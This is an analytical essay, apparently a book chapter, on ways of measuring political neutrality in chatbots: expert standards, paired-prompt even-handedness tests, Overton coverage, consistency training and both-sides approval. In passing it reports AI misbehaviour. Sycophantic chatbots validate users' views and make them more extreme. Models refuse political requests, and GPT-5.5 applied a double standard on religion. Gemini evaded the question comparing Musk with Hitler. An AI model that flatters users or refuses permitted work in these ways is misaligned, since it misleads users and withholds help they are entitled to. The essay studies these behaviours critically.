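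The standards for neutrality are laid out as a flowchart. An evaluator first classifies the user's request, because a fair answer to a factual question differs from one to a question about what should happen. On a "should" question, the chatbot has to present the positions without steering the user. If the question contains a false premise, the chatbot has to correct it without overcorrecting. When a user asks for an argument for one side, the neutral response is to write it rather than refuse. An answer also fails if it treats a weakly supported claim as equal to a strongly supported one. The experts kept this rule against false balance for facts but did not use it to settle questions of value.

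To find out whether the standards were clear enough to use, two experts independently judged about 160 answers. The researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 when the experts agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. The experts reached 0.72, above the researchers' threshold of 0.67, which corresponds to disagreeing on roughly 13 answers in 100. They agreed less about which way the failed answers leaned, scoring 0.65. The automated judge scored 0.86 against the experts' final verdicts on neutrality, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

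Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their method with two AI agents that had to invent their own standards for judging sources. Agreement with the experts on which sources were bad, where 0 is chance, was 0.79 for the judge that used the experts' standards, and 0.30 and 0.03 for the two agents. They conclude that capable models can't recover expert standards unaided. However, the unaided agents were at a disadvantage because they were scored against expert labels they had never seen. The result shows that the experts had standards a model would not come up with on its own, but not that those standards are correct.

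The same limit applies to the agreement scores. Two experts can agree closely because they apply the same mistaken rule. Goldfarb and colleagues do not claim to have found the best definition of neutrality, and they acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified people might set different standards. They recruited a bipartisan advisory board to guard against this, but have not yet tested whether a second panel would reach the same verdicts. When experts disagreed for good reasons, a larger group decided, by majority vote if necessary, so the automated judge learned a single answer even to questions the experts had found open.

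## Treating opposing sides alike

A poll or a panel of experts supplies a position, and critics measure how far a model departs from it. Even-handedness seems to need no such position, because a model's treatment of each side is the standard for its treatment of the other. Suppose a model writes one speech for the car charge and one against it, and a judge scores their quality as q₁ and q₂. Then

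bias = q₁ − q₂

The earlier measure, m − r, required a reference point r from outside the model. Here both terms come from the model's own answers, so we don't need to know what share of residents or transport specialists support the charge. People who disagree about the charge can still agree that both campaigns deserve a competent speech.

The difference is also zero when both speeches are terrible, or when the model refuses to write either. Developers who test for symmetry therefore measure helpfulness as well.

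### Paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test built on this idea. It has 1,350 pairs of requests, each on one contested topic, mostly from American politics. One request in a pair might be for an argument supporting the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other for an argument supporting the Republicans'. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, such as writing a persuasive essay, telling a funny story or evaluating evidence.

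The model under test answers each request once, with no follow-up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades the answers on three criteria:

- Even-handedness compares the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in the two answers. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.
- Opposing perspectives measures how often an answer acknowledges the other side, for example with a counterargument or a sentence beginning "however".
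- Refusals measures how often the model declines to help.

In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Scores for opposing perspectives were much lower, at 46% for Opus 4.1 and 34% for Grok 4. A model can score high on even-handedness and low on opposing perspectives because two equally one-sided essays count as even-handed.

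The comparison between companies was rough. Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt that told it to be even-handed, Grok and Llama with their own system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini with none. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so GPT-5's lower score is weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaved for its users.

Using Claude to grade Claude could bias the results, so Anthropic repeated some of the grading with other models. On whether a pair was even-handed, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 94% of the time and with GPT-5 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Because most pairs pass, graders would often agree by chance. The six models' average score was about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). On a scale where 0 is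 chance and 1 is perfect agreement, 92% is then about 0.56. If the human graders also passed 90% of pairs, their agreement would be barely better than chance.

The graders also applied different standards of equal treatment. In a 250-prompt sample in the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 and Claude differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer merely noted that the issue was complex, or both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Equal treatment has to be equal in some particular respect, and the two graders weighted politeness and substance differently.

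Claude's scores have since risen almost to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an even-handedness score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

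Anthropic announced even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, ran its own test of 36 mirrored prompt pairs on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A judge model from outside Anthropic passed between 34 and 36 of each model's pairs. These results are reassuring but imprecise, since 34 passes out of 36 are compatible with a true pass rate from about 82% to 98%.

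Other companies' models have more room to improve. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on Anthropic's pairs and reported scores of 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90% for GPT-5.5, 82% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 53% for Grok 4.3.

A model can score 99% and still fail completely on one subject, because Anthropic gives every pair equal weight and each topic has about nine pairs. A model that treated the two sides of the abortion debate unequally in all nine would lose only 0.7 points, although abortion might dominate an election campaign. Anthropic suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public, which would require a poll.

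### OpenAI's reference answers

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. On border policy, the charged liberal question mentions "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative question begins "Our country is being invaded".

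The versions are not mirror images. On family values, one charged question is about women's bodily autonomy and the other is about why young women see children as a curse. It would make little sense to require equally long or equally favourable answers to these. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, therefore grades each answer by itself on five "axes" of bias:

- User invalidation means dismissing the user's viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
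- User escalation means echoing and amplifying the user's political stance.
- Personal political expression means presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage means emphasising one perspective where several legitimate ones exist and the user has not asked for only one.
- Political refusals means declining a political question without a valid reason.

The grader combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The older models scored at worst 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions made answers less objective than charged conservative ones did.

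OpenAI also applied the grader to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of political bias. But most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics. If 1% of answers were political, 0.01% of all answers would equal 1% of the political ones.

A grader that scores one answer at a time needs a standard for a good answer. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate the standard of objectivity in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, and used them to develop the grading instructions and check the grader's scores. Those answers therefore serve as the reference point that symmetry was supposed to make unnecessary. If the reference answer on the car charge discussed congestion, air quality and fares but left out night-shift workers, a grader tuned to it might score other answers that leave them out as unbiased.

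Two of the axes also require judgements about content. Scoring asymmetric coverage requires deciding which viewpoints are legitimate, and a refusal counts as bias only if the Model Spec does not justify it. A company with a different specification could score the same answer differently.

OpenAI's reference answers score above zero on its test. The company cites this as a sign that the grading is strict, which may well be true. But it also means that a score of zero doesn't represent the standard those answers were meant to illustrate. A model that scores 0.10 could be much worse than the reference answers or about as good, so comparing its score with theirs is more informative than comparing it with zero.

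### Covering every reasonable view

Both companies' tests mostly place political views on a line from left to right, but many questions have more than two answers. Someone might oppose the car charge because it costs too much, because it is too low to reduce traffic, or because the city should improve its buses first. Overton pluralism is the proposal that a model's response should include every position a society considers reasonable. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can advocate in public without seeming extreme.

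*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) introduced the idea of Overton pluralism for language models. It defines an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" (quoted in Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, 2025). A view can therefore enter the Overton window through either expert judgement or public opinion. The 2024 paper also warns that a badly drawn window can lead to false balance.

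Poole-Dayan and colleagues drew the window by asking people. They recruited 1,208 Americans to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each of them three of 60 questions. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on at least ten statements by other participants, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented their perspective. A program then grouped people who had voted alike, and the researchers treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4. The score is

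coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints in the window

averaged over all the questions. On gun control there were six viewpoints. An answer that represented only supporters of stricter laws (61% of participants) and people with a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a version weighted by the size of each group, which would give the same answer about 0.66. Choosing between the two versions means choosing between equal space for each view and equal weight for each person.

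The average score was 0.39 unweighted and 0.48 weighted. A hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.52, and seven of the eight models scored below that. One reason may be that people who share a view disagree about whether an answer represents it. Even with the best answer from any of the eight models chosen for each viewpoint, coverage was only 0.69.

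The scores for small groups are unreliable. The 1,208 people answered three questions each, so about 60 people answered any one question. The score for a viewpoint held by 5% of them therefore depends on the ratings of about three people, but that viewpoint counts as much in the unweighted score as one held by 37.

Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them for 15 of the questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the predicted and human scores. But they calculated this by replacing one model's human ratings at a time with predictions and keeping the human ratings for the other seven, which makes a high correlation likely. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. The largest error was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Gemini ranked first and people ranked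 seventh.

Coverage and perceived neutrality may also conflict. Earlier researchers had asked human readers to rate seven models for slant, and the models with better coverage tended to seem more slanted. The correlation of −0.41 is weak evidence with so few models, but the pattern makes sense because a bland centrist answer may offend nobody and still leave out most of what people think.

Developers can train for coverage directly, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does with small models. But a model can raise its coverage by adding views that hardly anyone holds, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends checking that people support the views a model lists. According to *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, models also include fewer perspectives once a user has revealed a belief. A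 model could therefore cover the window well in a test but badly in a conversation with a committed opponent of the car charge.

### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues hold the purest version of the symmetry position. To them, bias means applying different standards to different sides, so a person can have a strong opinion and still be unbiased. Someone who hates cats, for example, is not biased against cats if he dislikes all animals equally. They look for bias in small rhetorical choices. "The charge cut traffic, although it raised costs" and "The charge raised costs, although it cut traffic" contain the same facts but leave different impressions.

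The test has 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. The model has to argue for and against each subject. One judge compares the two answers in a pair, using a list of 38 manipulative techniques, and the average result is called Sentiment Consistency. Another judge rates the helpfulness of each answer separately, and the average is called Helpfulness Consistency.

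The study uses both measures because a model can score well on either one and still behave badly. If it hedges everything, it will be consistent but unhelpful, and if it adopts whatever slant the user wants, it will be helpful but manipulative.

To train a model, Phan and colleagues first had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, which they call anchors. They then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A judge placed each answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with the highest reward for 3, the midpoint between the anchors. For these prompts the reward was

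reward = balance × helpfulness

The scores for balance and helpfulness were multiplied, so a perfectly balanced but useless answer received no reward. For a separate set of prompts, the reward depended on helpfulness alone. Each set had about 500 prompts.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
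| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

GPT-5.5 graded these answers but was not the judge used in training, so the results don't simply reflect what the training judge rewarded. Training also raised the model's score on Anthropic's pairs from 82% to 98%, although those pairs use very different wording. This is good evidence that a developer can train a model to treat paired requests more alike, at least in single replies. A system prompt had much less effect. Using Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness as the prompt made Claude models more consistent in tone but less helpful, and the average of the two scores hardly changed.

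The name "Helpfulness Consistency" is misleading, however, because the metric averages separate ratings. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helped both. Distinguishing the two models requires comparing the responses within each pair.

This method's reference point is the midpoint between the anchors. On a scale of opinion from −10 (left) to +10 (right), if Gemini writes a mild left-wing anchor at −4 and a fierce right-wing one at +8, answers at +2 get the highest reward. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that lopsided anchors will train a model to give slanted answers as if they were balanced. They checked the anchors that several models produced before choosing Gemini's, but have not tried anchors written by people.

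### Who chooses the pairs

Choosing the pairs also involves political judgement. Phan and colleagues pair Islam, as a left-coded topic, with Christianity, as a right-coded one. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise each religion, it wrote a long list of charges against Christianity but declined a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique. This is a clear double standard if the two requests are equivalent, but someone who thinks a religious minority needs more protection from hostile generalisations would deny that they are.

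Pairing Obama with Reagan assumes that the two deserve about equal praise and criticism. If the test paired Obama with Richard Nixon, who resigned over Watergate, a model that criticised both equally would leave out a relevant difference between them. The designers have to judge the politicians' records to decide which opponents are comparable before they can count unequal treatment as bias.

The problem is smaller when a pair consists of one proposal and its negation. A grader can compare "argue for the car charge" with "argue against the car charge" without deciding which politicians resemble each other. But equal quality can still be hard to judge if one side has better evidence. A model that cites eight good studies for the charge and three against it may be citing all the good studies that exist. Requiring equally strong evidence in both essays would then push it to hide studies or invent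 them. Equal effort is a more sensible requirement than equal persuasiveness, but a grader who sees only the finished essays can't easily tell whether the weaker one reflects less effort or weaker evidence.

### How a word limit changed the result

A test's format can create much of the asymmetry it measures. In the Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked several models more than two dozen political questions and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 43% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers.

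Schaul had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level, without using the first person or giving "the essay" a title. Anthropic objected that this was not how most people use Claude, which usually has more room for context. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers.

A later replication got similar results with the same instructions, then removed them in stages.

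| Test | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 80% | 43% |
| Replication without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Replication without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Replication without instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

For both models, the instructions accounted for more than half of the one-sided answers, although the instructions never mentioned politics. The word "essay" may have contributed by suggesting a piece that argues for one side, but the replication was too small to establish that.

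The last row measures something else because the replication removed some questions as well as the instructions. The Post had asked, for example, whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The replication kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. That is a reasonable way to exclude proposals with little support, but it uses public opinion to decide when a model should present both sides.

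Longer answers pass more easily, since one sentence about the other side is enough to count as "both". A 30-word limit forces a model to prioritize, and GPT-5.5 usually chose a left-leaning argument. The Post's result is therefore still some evidence about the model and about the answers people get when they ask for something brief, but it is poor evidence of what ChatGPT usually tells people.

### Arguing both sides and choosing one

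A model can write equally good speeches for and against the car charge and still recommend the charge every time someone asks what it thinks. Comparing paired speeches can't reveal this preference, because the user chooses which side each speech takes. Anthropic's test includes some requests for the model's opinion, but it mainly compares how fully the model answers, not which side it takes.

The replication of the Post's test found a milder version of this. Language models graded the answers again for any sign of preference, with the instructions and fringe questions removed. They judged that 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers favoured the left at least slightly. Even so, 81.1% of its answers contained arguments from both sides. For Claude Opus 4.8, 29.5% of answers showed a leftward preference, and all of them presented both sides.

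Phan and colleagues tested preferences more directly by making models choose between policy proposals and comparing the choices with those of American politicians. Consistency training moved Qwen's choices somewhat towards the centre, although the researchers had not trained it to do so. They caution that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position. They suggest that developers might instead use another outside reference point, the preferences of a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people deliberate before recommending a policy.

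Developers can also train a model not to take sides, and OpenAI's test penalises a model for presenting political opinions as its own. This works well if people mostly want information. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in the week of conversations it analysed, users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude, or roughly one in fifty of the conversations about elections.

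Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were far more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in other contests. Voters often know little about these contests, so a small preference in the model's answer could have more influence there than in a Senate race. Two equally good campaign speeches would not give these voters the help they want, and a model that goes further has to decide which considerations matter most.

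## Seeking answers that both sides approve of

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a language model judge whether an answer is fair, following instructions the company wrote. The alternative is to ask people who disagree about the issue. On this view, an answer about the car charge is neutral if the charge's supporters and opponents both accept it. This method doesn't require anyone to work out first where the political centre lies.

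### Which way readers think a model leans

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked readers to judge the slant of the answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which model had written them, and made 180,126 judgements about which party the answers favoured.

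Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Democrats saw this lean too, though less strongly than Republicans did. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived lean, about four times that of Google's, and xAI's came second. In a later run, with models released by late summer 2025, readers placed xAI's Grok furthest left. Hall writes in *AI’s Political Architecture* that Google's Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable lean. The Democrats' ratings are the most convincing evidence of a left lean, because Democrats have little reason to complain about left-leaning answers.

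One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. An Alibaba model said yes, because an execution leaves no second chance, and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. Readers saw this answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Readers saw less slant in such answers, rated them as better and were more inclined to trust them. The instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans.

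In the later run, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when the answers seemed unslanted. Hall concludes that Americans, on the whole, don't want a chatbot that echoes their politics. That may be right, but agreeing with an answer may make readers both less likely to notice its slant and more likely to rate it highly.

### Maximum equal approval

A model that refuses to answer has no slant, but it is no use to either side. Stray and colleagues therefore use Stray's standard of maximum equal approval, which selects the answer that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible.

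Let x be a user's question and y a possible answer. Write s₁(x, y) for the average approval of that answer among people on one side of the issue, and s₂(x, y) for the average on the other. Some answers can be ruled out at once, because a different answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, P(x). The neutral answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

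y* = arg min |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, over all y in P(x)

Along the frontier, one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls. The two sides' approval can therefore be equal at no more than one level. If there were two such levels, both sides would prefer the higher, so the lower would not be on the frontier. A point of equal approval exists as long as some answers favour each side and small changes of wording shift approval smoothly.

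To test the idea, Stray and colleagues chose 20 American controversies about values, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They took almost all their 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some highly charged. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick gave their default answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a "balanced" answer, which gave each side a short paragraph of equal length and ended with the trade-offs. Every answer was limited to about 150 words.

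Each of the 7,434 participants stated their position on four issues, read one answer about each issue, and rated it without knowing which model had written it. The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings. The main measure is agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it was the neutral answer |
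|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 of 20 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

The two sides' average ratings of Grok's default answers differ by 0.01, the same gap as for the balanced answers. But both sides rate the balanced answers 0.08 higher, so Grok's are not on the frontier. GPT's default answers are on the frontier because liberals rate them above the balanced ones, but their gap is 0.12. Claude's are also on the frontier, with a gap of 0.06. The balanced answers have a smaller gap than either, so they are selected.

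Stray and colleagues made the selection separately for each issue, and the balanced answer won on 60% of them. Some of those results are uncertain. About 186 people read each kind of answer on each issue, or 93 from each side if the sides were the same size. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between the sides would have a standard error of about 0.04. The averages across all 20 issues are much more certain.

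Readers' approval fell surprisingly little when they read a balanced answer instead of an argument for their own side. Conservatives' approval fell by 0.06 from 0.74, and liberals' fell by the same amount from 0.75, a drop of about 8% for each. Their ratings of fairness fell by 2% at most. But conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to readers who disapproved of including the other side at all.

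A score of 0.68 lies between "neither agree nor disagree" (0.5) and "agree" (0.75). It does not mean that 68% of people approved. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, which is mild approval. Stray guessed in 2025 that on a question as bitter as whether the war in Gaza was a genocide, the best answer might satisfy only 20% of each side. The study doesn't show whether he was too pessimistic, because none of its 20 issues was about a war.

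The main question had also changed. Stray originally wanted to ask people whether an answer fairly included their view, not whether it was the text they wanted. The new wording, "I approve of this AI response", is closer to asking what they want. But participants also rated fairness and inclusion, and the balanced answers did well on every measure.

One advantage of the method is that it needs no general left-right scale, because the sides are the people who disagree about the issue at hand. Most participants took the liberal position on some of their four issues and the conservative position on others. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty followed the left-right pattern only loosely. But somebody still has to decide what the disagreement is about. For gun control, Stray and colleagues compared several survey questions and chose one that contrasted stricter measures with broad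 Second Amendment rights. A question about background checks would have divided people differently and might have made a different answer neutral.

### Why approval might amount to neutrality

Stray and colleagues appeal to three philosophers. John Stuart Mill thought people should engage with opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society, so they could not tailor the principles to suit themselves. Jürgen Habermas wanted everyone to take part in political debate as equals.

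All three support giving each side a proper hearing, but none quite leads to equal approval. Mill's reader should face the strongest opposing case whether or not she likes it. Stray and colleagues themselves expect that stronger arguments for one side will make the answer seem less fair to the other. Someone behind the veil of ignorance might prefer a correct answer to one that both sides approve of. And if one side has better arguments in a debate on equal terms, a good summary of the debate may well leave the other side less happy.

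The argument from mediation fits better. Mediators need both sides' trust for talks to continue, and Stray quotes one who calls the practice "multi-partial", meaning favouring everyone equally. Stray and colleagues likewise argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep people who disagree using the same source of information, instead of retreating to rival sources that only their own side trusts. If that is its purpose, approval from both sides is direct evidence of neutrality. Participants who approved of an answer tended to say that they could trust the model and would use it again, though they said so after reading a single short answer.

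Trust also affects whether a model can inform people, even when its evidence is excellent. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT persuaded Democrats and Republicans less after researchers led them to think it was biased against their party.

A mediator, however, must satisfy both parties and help them reach an agreement, while a chatbot usually talks to one person, who may just want help deciding how to vote on the car charge. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that even a mediator with close ties to one party can sometimes succeed. They argue that society needs some widely used models that both sides trust, not that every model should be neutral.

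### What approval can reward

People like being agreed with, so approval is a risky target. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* describes three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Participants thought that chatbots that validated their beliefs were unbiased and that chatbots that challenged them were highly biased. They also held more extreme views, and were more certain of them, after talking to the validating chatbots.

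Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found something similar when 200 people discussed policies, such as a four-day working week, with different versions of one model. They told one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, that version's final answer was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the model without special instructions. Yet people trusted it less (3.73 out of 5, against 4.26) and found it less respectful. The versions also differed in tone, so people may have disliked how it disagreed with them rather than the disagreement itself.

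A developer who trained a model on each user's own approval could easily produce one that flatters its users. Equal approval is harder to exploit because both sides rate the same text. Conservatives approved most of GPT's conservative argument, but it scored only 0.48 with liberals and never came out as the neutral answer. This protection is weaker in conversation. Participants in the study rated answers to other people's questions, whereas a deployed model can often infer which side its user is on, and nobody from the other side reads the reply.

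An answer can also please both sides by saying very little. The participants' comments, which another language model sorted by theme, give some support to this worry. Among people who liked a default answer, 10% praised its evidence and 25% praised its account of real-world effects, compared with 3% and 16% for balanced answers. People who disliked an answer complained about clarity twice as often when it was a balanced answer as when it was a default one. Some of this may come from fitting two cases into 150 words. But people strongly disliked 4% of balanced answers, compared with 7% of default ones.

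The worst evasions would probably fail an approval test. In February 2024 someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that this was up to each person to decide. Neither American party seems likely to approve of that answer.

A bigger problem is that answers both sides approve of may not be accurate. Stray and colleagues chose questions of value, and they only conjecture that their method would also favour accurate answers, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. This should work when one side knows that a claim is false, but it won't work when both sides share a mistake. For example, Sapienza and Zingales found that the public and economists disagree strongly about "Buy American" rules, and a chatbot might please both political parties by repeating the popular view.

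This approach also fails when the truth is unwelcome to one side. Suppose an answer citing good evidence that charges cut traffic scores 0.76 with the car charge's supporters and 0.62 with its opponents. Without the evidence, the answer scores 0.68 and 0.67. Both versions are on the frontier, and the rule picks the one without the evidence.

In *Politically Neutral AI*, Stray (2025) proposed investigating this by testing factual questions as well as value questions, and by checking whether people who changed their minds moved towards the better-supported view. The published study did neither. Hall and his coauthors also plan to test questions on which the facts are clear, and Hall suspects that readers may see even a plain statement of facts as biased.

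Like an even split, equal approval gives a small group as much influence as a large one. Suppose 90% of the public supports a policy. One answer has an approval score of 0.80 among supporters and 0.50 among opponents, for an average of 0.77. Another scores 0.60 with both. The rule selects the second answer, which lowers approval by 0.20 for nine people in every ten and raises it by 0.10 for the tenth. Stray and colleagues reply that minorities often have less power, and that a faction shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. The point about power is true of many minorities, but not of a small industry lobbying against regulation.

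A group gets this influence only if it counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest a method of grouping opinions that guarantees representation to any like-minded group with at least 1/k of the population, where k is the number of sides. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. With five, the guarantee starts at 20% of the population, so the opponents in the example might have half the influence over the answer or none.

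### Whether partisans can recognise a fair account

The method assumes that people can recognise a fair answer even when they disagree with half of it. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) gives reason to doubt this. In its experiment, 144 Stanford students watched the same 36 minutes of television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. They rated the coverage from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. Pro-Israeli students gave it 2.9 on average and pro-Arab students 6.7, so each group thought the coverage favoured the other side.

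The groups also disagreed about what they had watched. Pro-Israeli students recalled that 57% of the references to Israel were unfavourable, while pro-Arab students put it at 26%. Each group expected the programmes to turn neutral viewers against its own side. The groups still disagreed about fairness after Vallone and colleagues controlled statistically for what they recalled, so different recollections explained only part of the dispute. Someone who believes that the truth lies almost entirely on one side will find an even account too favourable to the other.

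More information may not help, since the partisans who considered themselves best informed saw the most bias. Students who took neither side rated the coverage 3.8, so it may not have been perfectly even, but that can't explain why the partisans erred in opposite directions. *A Three-Decade Retrospective on the Hostile Media Effect* (Perloff, 2015) reports that scores of later experiments and surveys have found the same pattern.

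Participants in the PARETO study received balanced answers much more warmly, probably in part because they cared less. Before the Beirut experiment, Vallone and colleagues had asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate articles about the 1980 election, and found that they did not generally see hostile bias. Few of those readers had strong feelings about either candidate. Many Americans with an opinion on school vouchers are probably more like those readers than like students who had joined pro-Arab or pro-Israeli associations. Approval of balanced answers fell sharply where feelings run higher, as among conservatives on abortion.

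The source may matter too. The Stanford students inferred that the programmes' editors personally opposed their side. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people viewed chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them. That advantage could disappear as politicians argue about which chatbots are "woke". The format probably helped as well, because a short text is harder to misremember when it is still on the screen and your side has its own paragraph.

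Partisans also appear to respond to what a text says, not only to who wrote it. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had a language model rewrite opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. Replacing emotive words with milder synonyms did not change conservatives' trust in the headlines, but reframing the issue increased it, and liberals did not object. When the researchers asked six models to simulate the readers, all six wrongly predicted that the synonyms would work, and three wrongly predicted a liberal backlash to the reframing. Given these errors, Stray and colleagues' hope of replacing some of their human raters with simulated ones seems premature.

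Some hostility toward chatbots doesn't change which answer has maximum equal approval, as long as both sides are equally hostile. Let t be an answer's lean, from −1 (entirely against the car charge) to 1 (entirely for it). Suppose supporters' approval is 0.7 + 0.2t and opponents' is 0.7 − 0.2t. The two are equal at t = 0, an answer with no lean. If both sides distrust chatbots and mark every answer down by 0.1, equal approval falls from 0.7 to 0.6 but still occurs at t = 0.

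If only the opponents mark answers down, their approval becomes 0.6 − 0.2t. The two sides' approval is then equal at t = −0.25, so the "neutral" answer leans a quarter of the way towards the opponents because they are harder to please. The balanced answers in the study had almost equal approval, so this doesn't seem to have happened there. But those participants had nothing to gain by marking answers down. If people knew a company was adjusting its chatbot until both sides approved equally, each side would have a reason to withhold approval.

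## Giving up on a single neutral point

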